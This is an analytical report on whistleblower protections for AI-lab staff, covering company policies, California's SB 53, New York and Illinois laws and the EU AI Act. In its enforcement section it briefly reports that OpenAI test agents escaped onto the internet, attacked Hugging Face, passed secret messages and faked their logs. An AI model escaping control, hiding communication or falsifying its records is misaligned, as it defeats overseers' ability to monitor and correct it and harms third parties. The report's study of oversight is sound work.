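The channel can enforce only what Anthropic has promised, and Anthropic has promised less since February 2026. The framework now separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It also describes the goals in the company's safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments. Missing one would therefore not be a breach in the same sense as skipping a required risk report, which an employee can report. Anthropic issued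 five versions of the framework between late February and early July, so anyone reporting a breach has to check which version applied at the time. The board must approve each change, and Anthropic must publish it by the day it takes effect, which makes it harder for the company to quietly rewrite a rule after breaking it.

A more serious problem is that the same officer approves relevant development and release decisions, receives reports of breaches and interprets the framework.

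### A test skipped to meet a launch date

Suppose a developer has a reporting procedure like Anthropic's and a safety framework that requires a test of cyberattack ability before every release. (Anthropic's framework moved away from prespecified tests in 2024.) The test takes nine days, but on the Monday before a Friday launch it has not started. The officer in charge of the framework approves the launch based on the previous model's results and schedules the test for the following week.

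An engineer who books the testing hardware notices the gap. On Monday evening she files an anonymous report that cites the rule, the approval and the empty slot in the calendar.

The engineer's report reaches the officer on Tuesday, after he has already made up his mind. Because he also interprets the framework, he can conclude that the old results satisfy it, and he may sincerely believe this. He records the report as unsubstantiated. The duty to notify the board promptly applies only to substantiated reports, so the directors read about this one in the next quarterly update, perhaps three months later. The officer has followed the reporting procedure, and the company releases the model on Friday without acting on the engineer's warning.

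She could have reported to the executive outside the officer's reporting line, who has no earlier decision to defend and can review the schedule afresh. But if that executive and the officer both answer to a chief executive who wants the launch on Friday, the executive may not feel much freer than the officer to delay it.

A board member has more authority to intervene, but whether the report reaches one may depend on how the engineer words it. Under a rule like Anthropic's, a report that "the officer approved a release without the required test" must also go to a board member because it describes the officer's conduct, while "the cyberattack test did not run" describes only a missing test. A company could avoid this problem by treating every report about a decision the officer approved as a report about the officer. The director who receives it should come from outside management, which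 Anthropic's framework does not require, and should be able to have the launch held until the board has seen the evidence.

An outside recipient of a whistleblower's report has no release date to meet. A regulator with the right powers could demand the testing records and compare them with the framework, though probably not before the release. The yearly procedural reviewer would arrive later still, but could establish that the test took place after the release. Managers who expect that finding have a reason to run the next test on time.

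The engineer would face similar delays at OpenAI. She could expect an acknowledgement by Wednesday, but if OpenAI treated her report as misconduct, the promised update might come almost four weeks after the launch. If it treated the report as a safety concern, Compliance might close the matter after finding that the right managers had made the decision with enough information. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. Those limits are reasonable for a report of expenses fraud, but a report about an imminent release needs an answer before the release.

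### Who receives a framework concern after a reorganisation

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the company's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams took over the work, and different people now handle biological and cyber risks.

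OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. It told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. It does not dispute that it assigned these areas to people in existing teams. Jain's predecessor left in July, and Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace him.

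The reorganisation did not formally change where employees send concerns about the Preparedness Framework. The January policy directs them to Compliance and does not mention the Preparedness team. But Compliance relies on "relevant subject matter experts" to judge each concern, and those experts may now work in the team whose decision the employee is questioning. If the person responsible for cyber risk agreed to postpone a test, Compliance could ask that same person whether the delay was acceptable. OpenAI's policy describes a check for conflicts of interest in misconduct cases, but not in reviews of safety concerns.

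Most concerns never reach Compliance, and OpenAI encourages staff to raise them through normal business channels first. Since the reorganisation, someone worried that a model's hacking skills would also help it escape control during research might have to persuade two risk leads, when before she could have gone to one team. If both disagree with her, her concern goes up to Jain. If one executive above Jain still oversees both research and safety, that person would then have to weigh the concern against the research schedule.

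There is a reasonable case that the new arrangement helps OpenAI find risks. TNW points out that warnings can be filed and forgotten in a central team, while specialists who work beside the engineers may spot problems sooner. OpenAI also slowed its next model in early August after finding that its cyber abilities had reached a critical threshold, so some part of the process still worked. But staff also need a reporting channel that bypasses the people responsible for a risk when those people have made the wrong decision, and this need grows the closer those people work to the product.

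OpenAI could let staff take a framework concern directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI found no such path in the January policy, and no right of appeal for someone who disagrees with Compliance. The need for one is greater at OpenAI because, as the Future of Life Institute notes, leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group.

### Ratings, staff surveys and missing figures

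The Future of Life Institute rated the companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 in its summer 2026 index. Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The institute assessed 29 items, drawing largely on an international standard, business guidelines and the EU's whistleblower directive, and adding some specific to AI. It relied on public documents and the companies' answers, and gave no points where it had no information, so a low score can reflect an undisclosed policy rather than a bad one.

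The order of the top three companies means little because some of their scores look wrong. OpenAI received a zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes a hotline through which Compliance can reply to anonymous reporters. Full marks on that item would raise its average to about 5.6, level with Google's. Google received a zero on whether it acknowledges reports within seven days, although it told the institute that it does. The gap between these companies and xAI is too large for such errors to explain.

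AIWI, which examined OpenAI's policy with help from outside legal scholars, called it the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's. It judged that the January revision had at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI had not shown how independent Compliance is from executives or made clear whether employees could enforce its promises in court. Most American technology companies can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and a general promise not to retaliate may not override that. AIWI warns that reporting only inside the company can leave people without legal protection. The US Supreme Court has held that the retaliation rules in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, cover only people who have reported to the SEC.

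AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that more than nine in ten retaliation cases against companies under these federal laws involved people who had reported internally. If about nine in ten whistleblowers report internally, they would make up about nine in ten cases even if internal and external reporting carried the same risk, so this finding does not show that internal reporting is more dangerous.

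A written policy also reveals little about how a company treats its critics. Meta scored moderately well, but it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. According to the Future of Life Institute, an emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. An AI researcher at Meta could reasonably take her case as a warning, even though it is not about AI safety.

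There is little evidence from staff on whether they trust these channels. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* describes interviews in which many staff did not know about their company's channels or did not trust them. Such interviews show that the problem exists but cannot show how common it is. AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people might raise, what stops them and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI does not appear to have published results. The survey will be a poor basis for ranking companies because respondents choose to take part and need not name their employer.

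Even reaching staff can be difficult. AIWI told Transformer, for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter after it ran a campaign asking the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

None of the five companies publishes figures on how many reports it receives, how many it substantiates or how often people who report suffer retaliation. All five scored zero on the institute's item for measuring effectiveness. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board must include some of this information, and the company could publish the totals without identifying anyone. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish yearly whistleblowing statistics.

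## California's SB 53: one law that joins all the mechanisms

Before 2026, no American law required an AI developer to have a safety framework or an anonymous channel for safety concerns. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to have both, to report on each new model, and to notify the state of serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), says the law will help build public trust while continuing to spur innovation.

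Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a developer's duties depend on its training compute and revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can cross the threshold by fine-tuning a model that was below it. A large frontier developer is one whose corporate group also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

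Outsiders can't always tell which companies meet SB 53's thresholds, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. By July, METR also named Google and Anthropic among the companies that the new state and European laws govern. An employee may therefore need to know a figure her company keeps confidential to be sure that SB 53 protects her. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the thresholds, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies meet them.

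### What developers must publish and report

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its models internally. The developer chooses the thresholds and tests. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, so it may weaken a promise as long as it explains why. Anthropic's own rule on publishing changes is stricter.

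When a frontier developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report with details such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. It can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can ask for it later.

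Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a model that only the company's own staff use needs no public report. Instead, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

Every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

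- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

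Only the last of these can occur before anyone has come to harm.

The statute also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is lawful if it was reasonable under the circumstances. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, even though some of the duties apply to them.

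### What the law gives insiders

The whistleblower sections protect covered employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. No frontier developer, large or small, may retaliate against a covered employee for a protected disclosure or use a contract or policy to prevent one. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the publication and reporting rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

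Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning here. Besides passing the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, the harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

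A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the billion dollars. The definition also excludes information already public in a similar form and lawful activity by the federal government. For whistleblower protection, the definition covers all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the computing threshold.

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It most naturally means California's, since the statute elsewhere assigns that office to review these reports. Luskin also questions, with better reason, whether a member of Congress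 counts as a federal authority. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

Large developers must also provide a reasonable internal process for covered employees to report anonymously. They must give the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done. At least once a quarter, they must share all reports and responses with officers and directors, except that no one receives reports that accuse them personally. The law requires more than OpenAI's published policy, which involves the board case by case.

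LawAI points out that a covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause, a higher standard, to be protected against retaliation. The statute does not explicitly forbid the company to try to work out who made a report. If the company identified and punished someone who had used the channel as intended, but whose honest worry was poorly founded, she could have no claim under SB 53.

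Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending each one a written notice every year and having them acknowledge it. The yearly notice may be more useful because the company has to decide who receives it, so an engineer who gets one has some evidence that her employer regards her as covered.

If a dispute reaches court, SB 53 applies the contributing-factor test and places the same heavy burden on the employer as the federal statutes do. An employee who wins can recover her lawyers' fees. She can also ask for an early order, which a judge should grant if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. The judge must consider the chilling effect on colleagues, and the order stays in force while the employer appeals. Ganz and Koch recommend something similar for the federal bill.

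From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly report with anonymised totals and other information about covered employees' disclosures. The disclosures themselves are exempt from public-records requests, but the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency.

### How the duties support each other

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026 and said the pause would last until it had stronger security controls. Such a promise would be only company policy without SB 53, but under that law a large developer would be acting illegally if it resumed work before installing controls its framework required. Any of its California employees could report the violation under section 1102.5.

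LawAI notes that the ban on misleading statements gives employees their first protected route for correcting what a company says about its framework, though only by telling the authorities. Employees can use the same route to report a change to the framework that the company never published or justified.

Employees can also disclose an incident that the company didn't report, because failing to report it is a violation. The reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so it may never start if the company monitors its models badly. An engineer's written report to her manager would make it hard for the company to deny that it knew. LawAI adds that companies have a reason to tell staff when they have notified OES, because employees will then know there is no unreported incident to take to the Attorney General.

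The summaries of internal risk are harder to check. An employee may have read an assessment but not the summary sent to OES, which she can't get through a public-records request. Only someone who has seen both could tell that the company left out something important.

A vague framework weakens all these connections. In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, complained that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting a breach, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). The allegation remains unproven. An employee can be protected even if the company's reading is right, but ambiguous wording makes it harder for her to know beforehand whether her own is reasonable.

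### Three people who know about the ninth test

Suppose the developer that left its ninth test out of the published report is a large frontier developer in California. A safety evaluator, a product engineer and a contractor all know that the model gave untrained people real help towards a biological weapon, and that the managers released the model anyway because they thought the test was badly run.

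The evaluator is a covered employee, since assessing this kind of risk is her job. She can report the missing result as a violation, because the published report must summarise the assessments made under the framework and their results. She can also report the release as a breach of the framework. The managers may answer that a botched test is not an assessment, or that a summary need not mention every experiment, but she needs only reasonable cause to believe otherwise. She can also report the danger itself. Evidence that the model gave more information than people could find online would help her, because the company might rely on the exclusion for public information.

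She can take either report to the Attorney General. To go to OES instead, she has to present her report as one about a violation and rely on section 1102.5, because SB 53 does not list OES as a recipient for warnings about danger.

The product engineer designs the model's chat interface and found the result in a shared folder. He is probably not a covered employee, although LawAI notes that a broad reading could cover much of a company's staff, such as everyone who works on information security. Section 1102.5 still protects him if he reports the omission or the breach to a government agency, his manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. According to LawAI, he would also benefit from the same burden of proof and could ask for an early court order. Once the company has released the model with an incomplete report, he has nearly as much protection as the evaluator.

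The engineer's position is much worse a month before the release. The company does not yet owe the public a report, and it may still delay the model as its framework requires, so he has no violation to report. The evaluator can already warn the Attorney General that the model is dangerous. The engineer would have to wait for the release or tell her and hope that she acts.

The contractor works for an outside firm and ran the ninth test himself. He knows more about it than the engineer does, but California's whistleblower statutes protect only employees. He can still contact the authorities, because the Attorney General's hotline takes calls from "persons" with information about possible violations, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. But if the developer then ends his contract, he has no claim under either section. SB 53's ban on silencing people by contract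 also applies only to covered employees. The federal immunity for trade secrets might protect him from a lawsuit, but it would not get him his work back.

A contractor who works full-time for one company for a long time might persuade a court that he is really an employee. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, also think a good lawyer could argue that the law covers some contractors. But a contractor would find out whether the law protected him only after he had lost the work.

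| | Safety evaluator | Product engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected if he or she reports the omission or the breach | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protected if he or she reports a danger that breaks no law | Yes | No | No |
| Protected recipients outside the company | The Attorney General or a federal authority; any government agency for a violation | Any government agency, for a violation | None |
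| Legal right to an anonymous internal channel | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Main protection | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 | None, unless a court treats him as an employee |

### Criticisms and replies

Early drafts of the bill would have protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, limited the new protections to covered employees. The final bill also lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and no longer mentioned outside audits. Ganz and Koch add that legislators removed protection for evaluation organisations at the last minute.

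Nobody has publicly explained who asked for these changes. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to identify the people involved. In letters in the legislative file, opponents strongly objected to the early whistleblower provisions. The Senate Rules Committee released no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

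Sunny Gandhi of Encode defended the narrower class, telling the Public Press that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protection unfairly, and that the drafters took the companies' concern for their trade secrets seriously. That concern would be stronger if the law protected disclosures to the press. A warning to the Attorney General is exempt from public-records requests, and the product engineer may already give the same office confidential information about a violation. It is hard to see why his report about a danger would threaten trade secrets more than his report about a violation.

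LawAI makes a better argument for the limit, that people responsible for these risks are well placed to judge them, so their reports will probably be better informed. But contractors who test models do much the same work as the employees the law covers. Covering only a small group also makes anonymous reports easier to trace, particularly if the company closes its reporting channel to everyone else.

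The threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries has drawn as much criticism as the definition of a covered employee. LawAI calls it unprecedented and notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. Hundreds of deaths from the same model might not qualify either if they occurred at different times and in different ways. LawAI also reads the definition of catastrophic risk as excluding a cyberattack or a murder that a model carries out on a person's orders, regardless of scale.

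The Public Press misreads section 1107.1 when it reports that the law mostly protects people only once harm has occurred. A covered employee can report a danger arising from a "foreseeable and material risk", which by definition may not have caused any harm yet. Three of the four critical safety incidents involve actual harm, but that list helps to decide who is a covered employee and what the company must report. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof of it. Tracy Rosenberg of the group Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to prove the size of a future disaster, and her objection still has some force in practice. A researcher with a worrying result may have no idea whether it could lead to ten deaths or a thousand, and a lawyer she consults may not know either.

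The remedies are also weaker than they look. LawAI puts the state's fine for retaliation at no more than $10,000, so a large developer could be fined a hundred times more for skipping a test than for firing the person who reported it. Luskin criticizes the statute for not specifying back pay or compensatory damages and for still allowing employers to require arbitration. LawAI answers part of this criticism by noting that employees can sue for damages under the existing Labor Code. For a company with over $500 million in revenue, a lawsuit is a much stronger deterrent than the fine.

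Ganz and Koch complain more broadly that SB 53 relies too much on employees to warn the state. A developer that discovers a new danger after releasing a model generally need not tell the state until someone has been harmed. They suggest that OES could solve this by specifying what companies' assessments must contain, but the statute doesn't appear to give the office that power. It lets OES set up the reporting systems and accept compliance with equivalent federal rules, so the Legislature would probably have to add a duty to report dangers.

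Defenders of the law compare it with what California could have passed. In September 2024, Newsom vetoed Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, which would have protected contractors and advisers and required yearly audits. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes SB 53 as "much narrower" and very light-touch. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Wiener said he had worked hard with the governor to write a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports starting with transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. These are reasonable arguments for leaving specific tests out of the law, but weaker ones for leaving out contractors, since protecting them would not tie the state to any particular technical standard.

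### Enforcement in the first year

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role. But according to the news site Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a state official at OES, told legislators on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, so it could have qualified only under the category for models that deceive their developer.

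The law excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability, so it falls outside that exclusion, although KQED says the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. If this behaviour also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI arguably had to report it. An employee who reasonably took that view could have told the Attorney General with the law's protection, even though OES later disagreed.

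The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, responded to the break-in by asking California to strengthen SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. The public has few ways to find out. From January 2027, OES must publish a yearly report on incidents, but Johnson (2025) points out that it will be anonymised, so readers will not learn which models were involved.

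Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the break-in and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says his office is also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. He sued the company in November, but the front page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws instead of SB 53. He does not appear to have won a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026.

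The state's ability to act on a tip also depends on its staff. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative in which no respondent from a frontier company was confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not say how many people responded, so the result is only a rough indication. They also report that the Attorney General's office planned to hire an AI expert.

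*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November, is mainly a guide for the officials who carry out the law. Its title describes SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose evidence, and the government checks their claims. Three of the most important decisions, according to the study, are which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. All three caused difficulty in the law's first year. Examples are the uncertain list of covered companies, the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex and the Hugging Face break-in.

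Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step but want California to build up independent evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. So far, the law has done more to make companies disclose than to help the state check their disclosures. It requires no audit, and LawAI notes that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The state and the companies also share a small pool of experts. One author of the Ziosi study has since joined OES, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers now works at OpenAI.

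California has started to work on independent checks. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations by 16 November on mandatory verification, auditors stationed inside AI companies and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Two other state laws set up a voluntary system of approved auditors and, from 2029, a compulsory register of people who audit AI, but neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

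The federal government could also undo some of this. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, the Public Press reports. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If a court struck down its publication and reporting duties, section 1102.5 would remain in force, but the product engineer would no longer have a violation of those duties to report.

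### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Both are very similar to SB 53 but protect insiders more broadly. New York relies on its general whistleblower law, which covers dangers as well as violations. LawAI notes that the law also covers contractors and that a risk of serious harm to one person can count as a danger. All three people who knew about the ninth test could therefore probably have warned a New York official before the release. But New York does not require an outside audit, so the official would have no auditor's report to compare with their warning.

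Like California, Illinois gives special protection to covered employees, but it lets them report catastrophic risks to the state's emergency management agency as well as to the Attorney General. Illinois's general whistleblower law also covers reports of danger, so the product engineer would not need to wait for the company to break a rule before reporting.

The yearly audit that Illinois requires from 2028 could make such warnings easier to check. According to METR, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must explain any material departure from the required procedures and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

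An employee who knew about the ninth test might want to tell the auditor directly. The auditor is not on SB 315's list of recipients for covered employees, but the act has a separate protection for disclosures that names no recipient. If courts read that protection as broadly as its wording allows, it would cover her telling the auditor which log to ask for.

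## The European Union: a reporting channel to the AI Office

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects many more people than SB 53. It covers anyone who learns of a breach of EU law through their work, including contractors, job applicants and unpaid trainees. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Insiders can report these breaches to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. But American companies build most of those models, so many of the people who know them best work outside the EU, where the directive may not protect them.

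### Who the Directive protects and where they can report

A directive requires governments to write its rules into national law, so an employee in Dublin who loses her job after making a report would normally sue under Irish law. Governments can give whistleblowers more protection than the Directive requires, but not less.

Besides employees, the Directive covers self-employed people, shareholders, directors, and staff of contractors and suppliers. It also protects companies that a whistleblower owns or works for, and treats early cancellation of a service contract as retaliation. If a developer cancelled a testing firm's contract because one of the firm's evaluators had reported the developer, the firm itself could have a claim. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to give American evaluation organisations a similar right.

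A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach the Directive covers. The breach need not have happened yet, as long as it is "very likely to occur". Conduct that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose also counts as a breach. The Directive does not cover dangers that no EU law addresses, so in this respect it is narrower than the general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois.

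She can report in three ways:

- **Inside the company.** Every company with 50 or more workers must have a reporting channel and put an impartial person or department in charge of following up. It must open the channel to its own workers and may open it to contractors.
- **To an authority.** She can do this at any time, without reporting internally first. Governments must encourage people to try the internal channel when it could solve the problem and they see no risk of retaliation, but they cannot insist on it. The authority has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.
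- **To the public.** The Directive protects her if she has reported to an authority that took no appropriate action in time. It also protects her if she reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an authority would probably not deal with it, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

Under the Directive, a whistleblower whose internal report goes unanswered must also report to an authority before going public, unless one of the exceptions applies. A tester who waited three months for her employer to reply and then called a journalist could lose her protection. Koivula and Koch, in their 2025 guide to the Directive for AI whistleblowers, suggest instead that an unanswered internal report is enough to justify going public.

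Recipients must keep confidential a whistleblower's name and any detail that could reveal it. If she belongs to a five-person team, for example, an authority should not simply forward her memo to the company. The authority can reveal her identity without her consent only if the law requires this for an investigation or court case, and it must normally warn her first. Each country decides whether its authorities have to accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously still has protection if the employer later identifies her.

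If an employer dismisses a worker after she makes a report, the court presumes retaliation. The employer of the engineer who reported an unsafe release and then missed two deadlines would have to prove that it dismissed her for the missed deadlines and that they justified the dismissal.

The Directive also settles when a whistleblower can hand over confidential documents, which the federal bill in Congress leaves open. She can do so, even if they contain trade secrets, if she reasonably believes they are necessary to reveal the breach. She is not liable for how she obtained them unless that was itself a crime. No contract can waive these rights or force her into arbitration, and governments must penalise companies that hinder reporting.

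### How AI violations came under the Directive

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons* gives the full text of the AI Act's whistleblower provision. The provision, a single sentence, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the protection of the people who make them.

Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which had come into force six days earlier, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change Article 87 or its starting date. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments.

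The Omnibus has reduced what people can report for now. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, an employee who sees her company skip the checks on such software has no breach of those requirements to report, although the company may be breaking data protection law. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build.

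Before August 2026, the Directive covered AI only where the issue fell under another law the Directive listed. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) lists product safety, consumer protection, personal data and information security as areas that might apply. An engineer could probably have reported under the Directive that a chatbot leaked its users' conversations, but it is much less clear that she could have reported a failure to test a model for biological weapons risks.

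The AI Whistleblower Initiative argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the Directive already covered the whole AI Act, because the Act is a product safety law. This argument is weak because the Directive protects reports about particular laws listed in its annex, and no amendment made by the end of 2024 added the AI Act. Anyone who lost their job over a report before August 2026 may still have to rely on the argument.

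Gaps in national law can also weaken protection. By July 2025 every member state had adopted a whistleblower law, but Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report that found several deficient, including in their protection against retaliation. They also expected some countries to be slow to add the AI Act to their laws. Where a law still omits it, an employer could argue that the law does not cover an employee's report. The employee could reply that the AI Act applies directly throughout the EU, but she would have to test that argument in court after losing her job.

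### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened its own reporting channel on 24 November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the channel is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models or of other AI systems that the Office supervises. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. A secure inbox lets the Office ask them questions and tell them how the case is progressing.

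The inbox makes an anonymous report much more useful. If someone writes only that a company left a test out of its report, the Office may not know what to ask the company for. Through the inbox, the Office can ask that person which version of the model the company tested, when it ran the test and what the log is called.

AIWI, which advised the Office on the channel's policies, says that three designated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The Office has voluntarily adopted the Directive's deadlines for national authorities to acknowledge reports and give feedback. People who report to an EU body have the same protection against retaliation as those who report to a national authority, but it is less clear what they could do if the Office broke its promise of confidentiality.

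Insiders need to choose the right form, because the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which is for ordinary complaints, requires a name and contact details. So does the Commission's separate channel for companies that build products on another company's model.

The AI Office invites a wider range of reports than the law protects. Besides possible violations of the Act, it welcomes information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The Directive protects only reports of breaches. An engineer who warns the Office about something dangerous but legal may therefore have no claim if her employer fires her, even if the Office takes her warning seriously.

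The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the tool has received or what became of them. The Directive calls for yearly statistics from member states that have them, but these cover reports to national authorities, not to the AI Office. California's Attorney General must publish anonymised totals from 2027.

### The duties an insider can help to check

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market or society. It presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

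The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025, details how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Under the Code, both a company's own staff and independent outside evaluators should test a model. The company can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The AI Office would find it hard to check whether the search really failed from the company's paperwork alone, but an employee who knows that two qualified organisations applied and never got an answer could tell the Office.

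A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The theft of a model's weights can therefore require a report within five days even if nobody is hurt, whereas SB 53 requires a report only if the theft causes death or injury. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so an engineer's dated message to her manager could show that the company reported too late.

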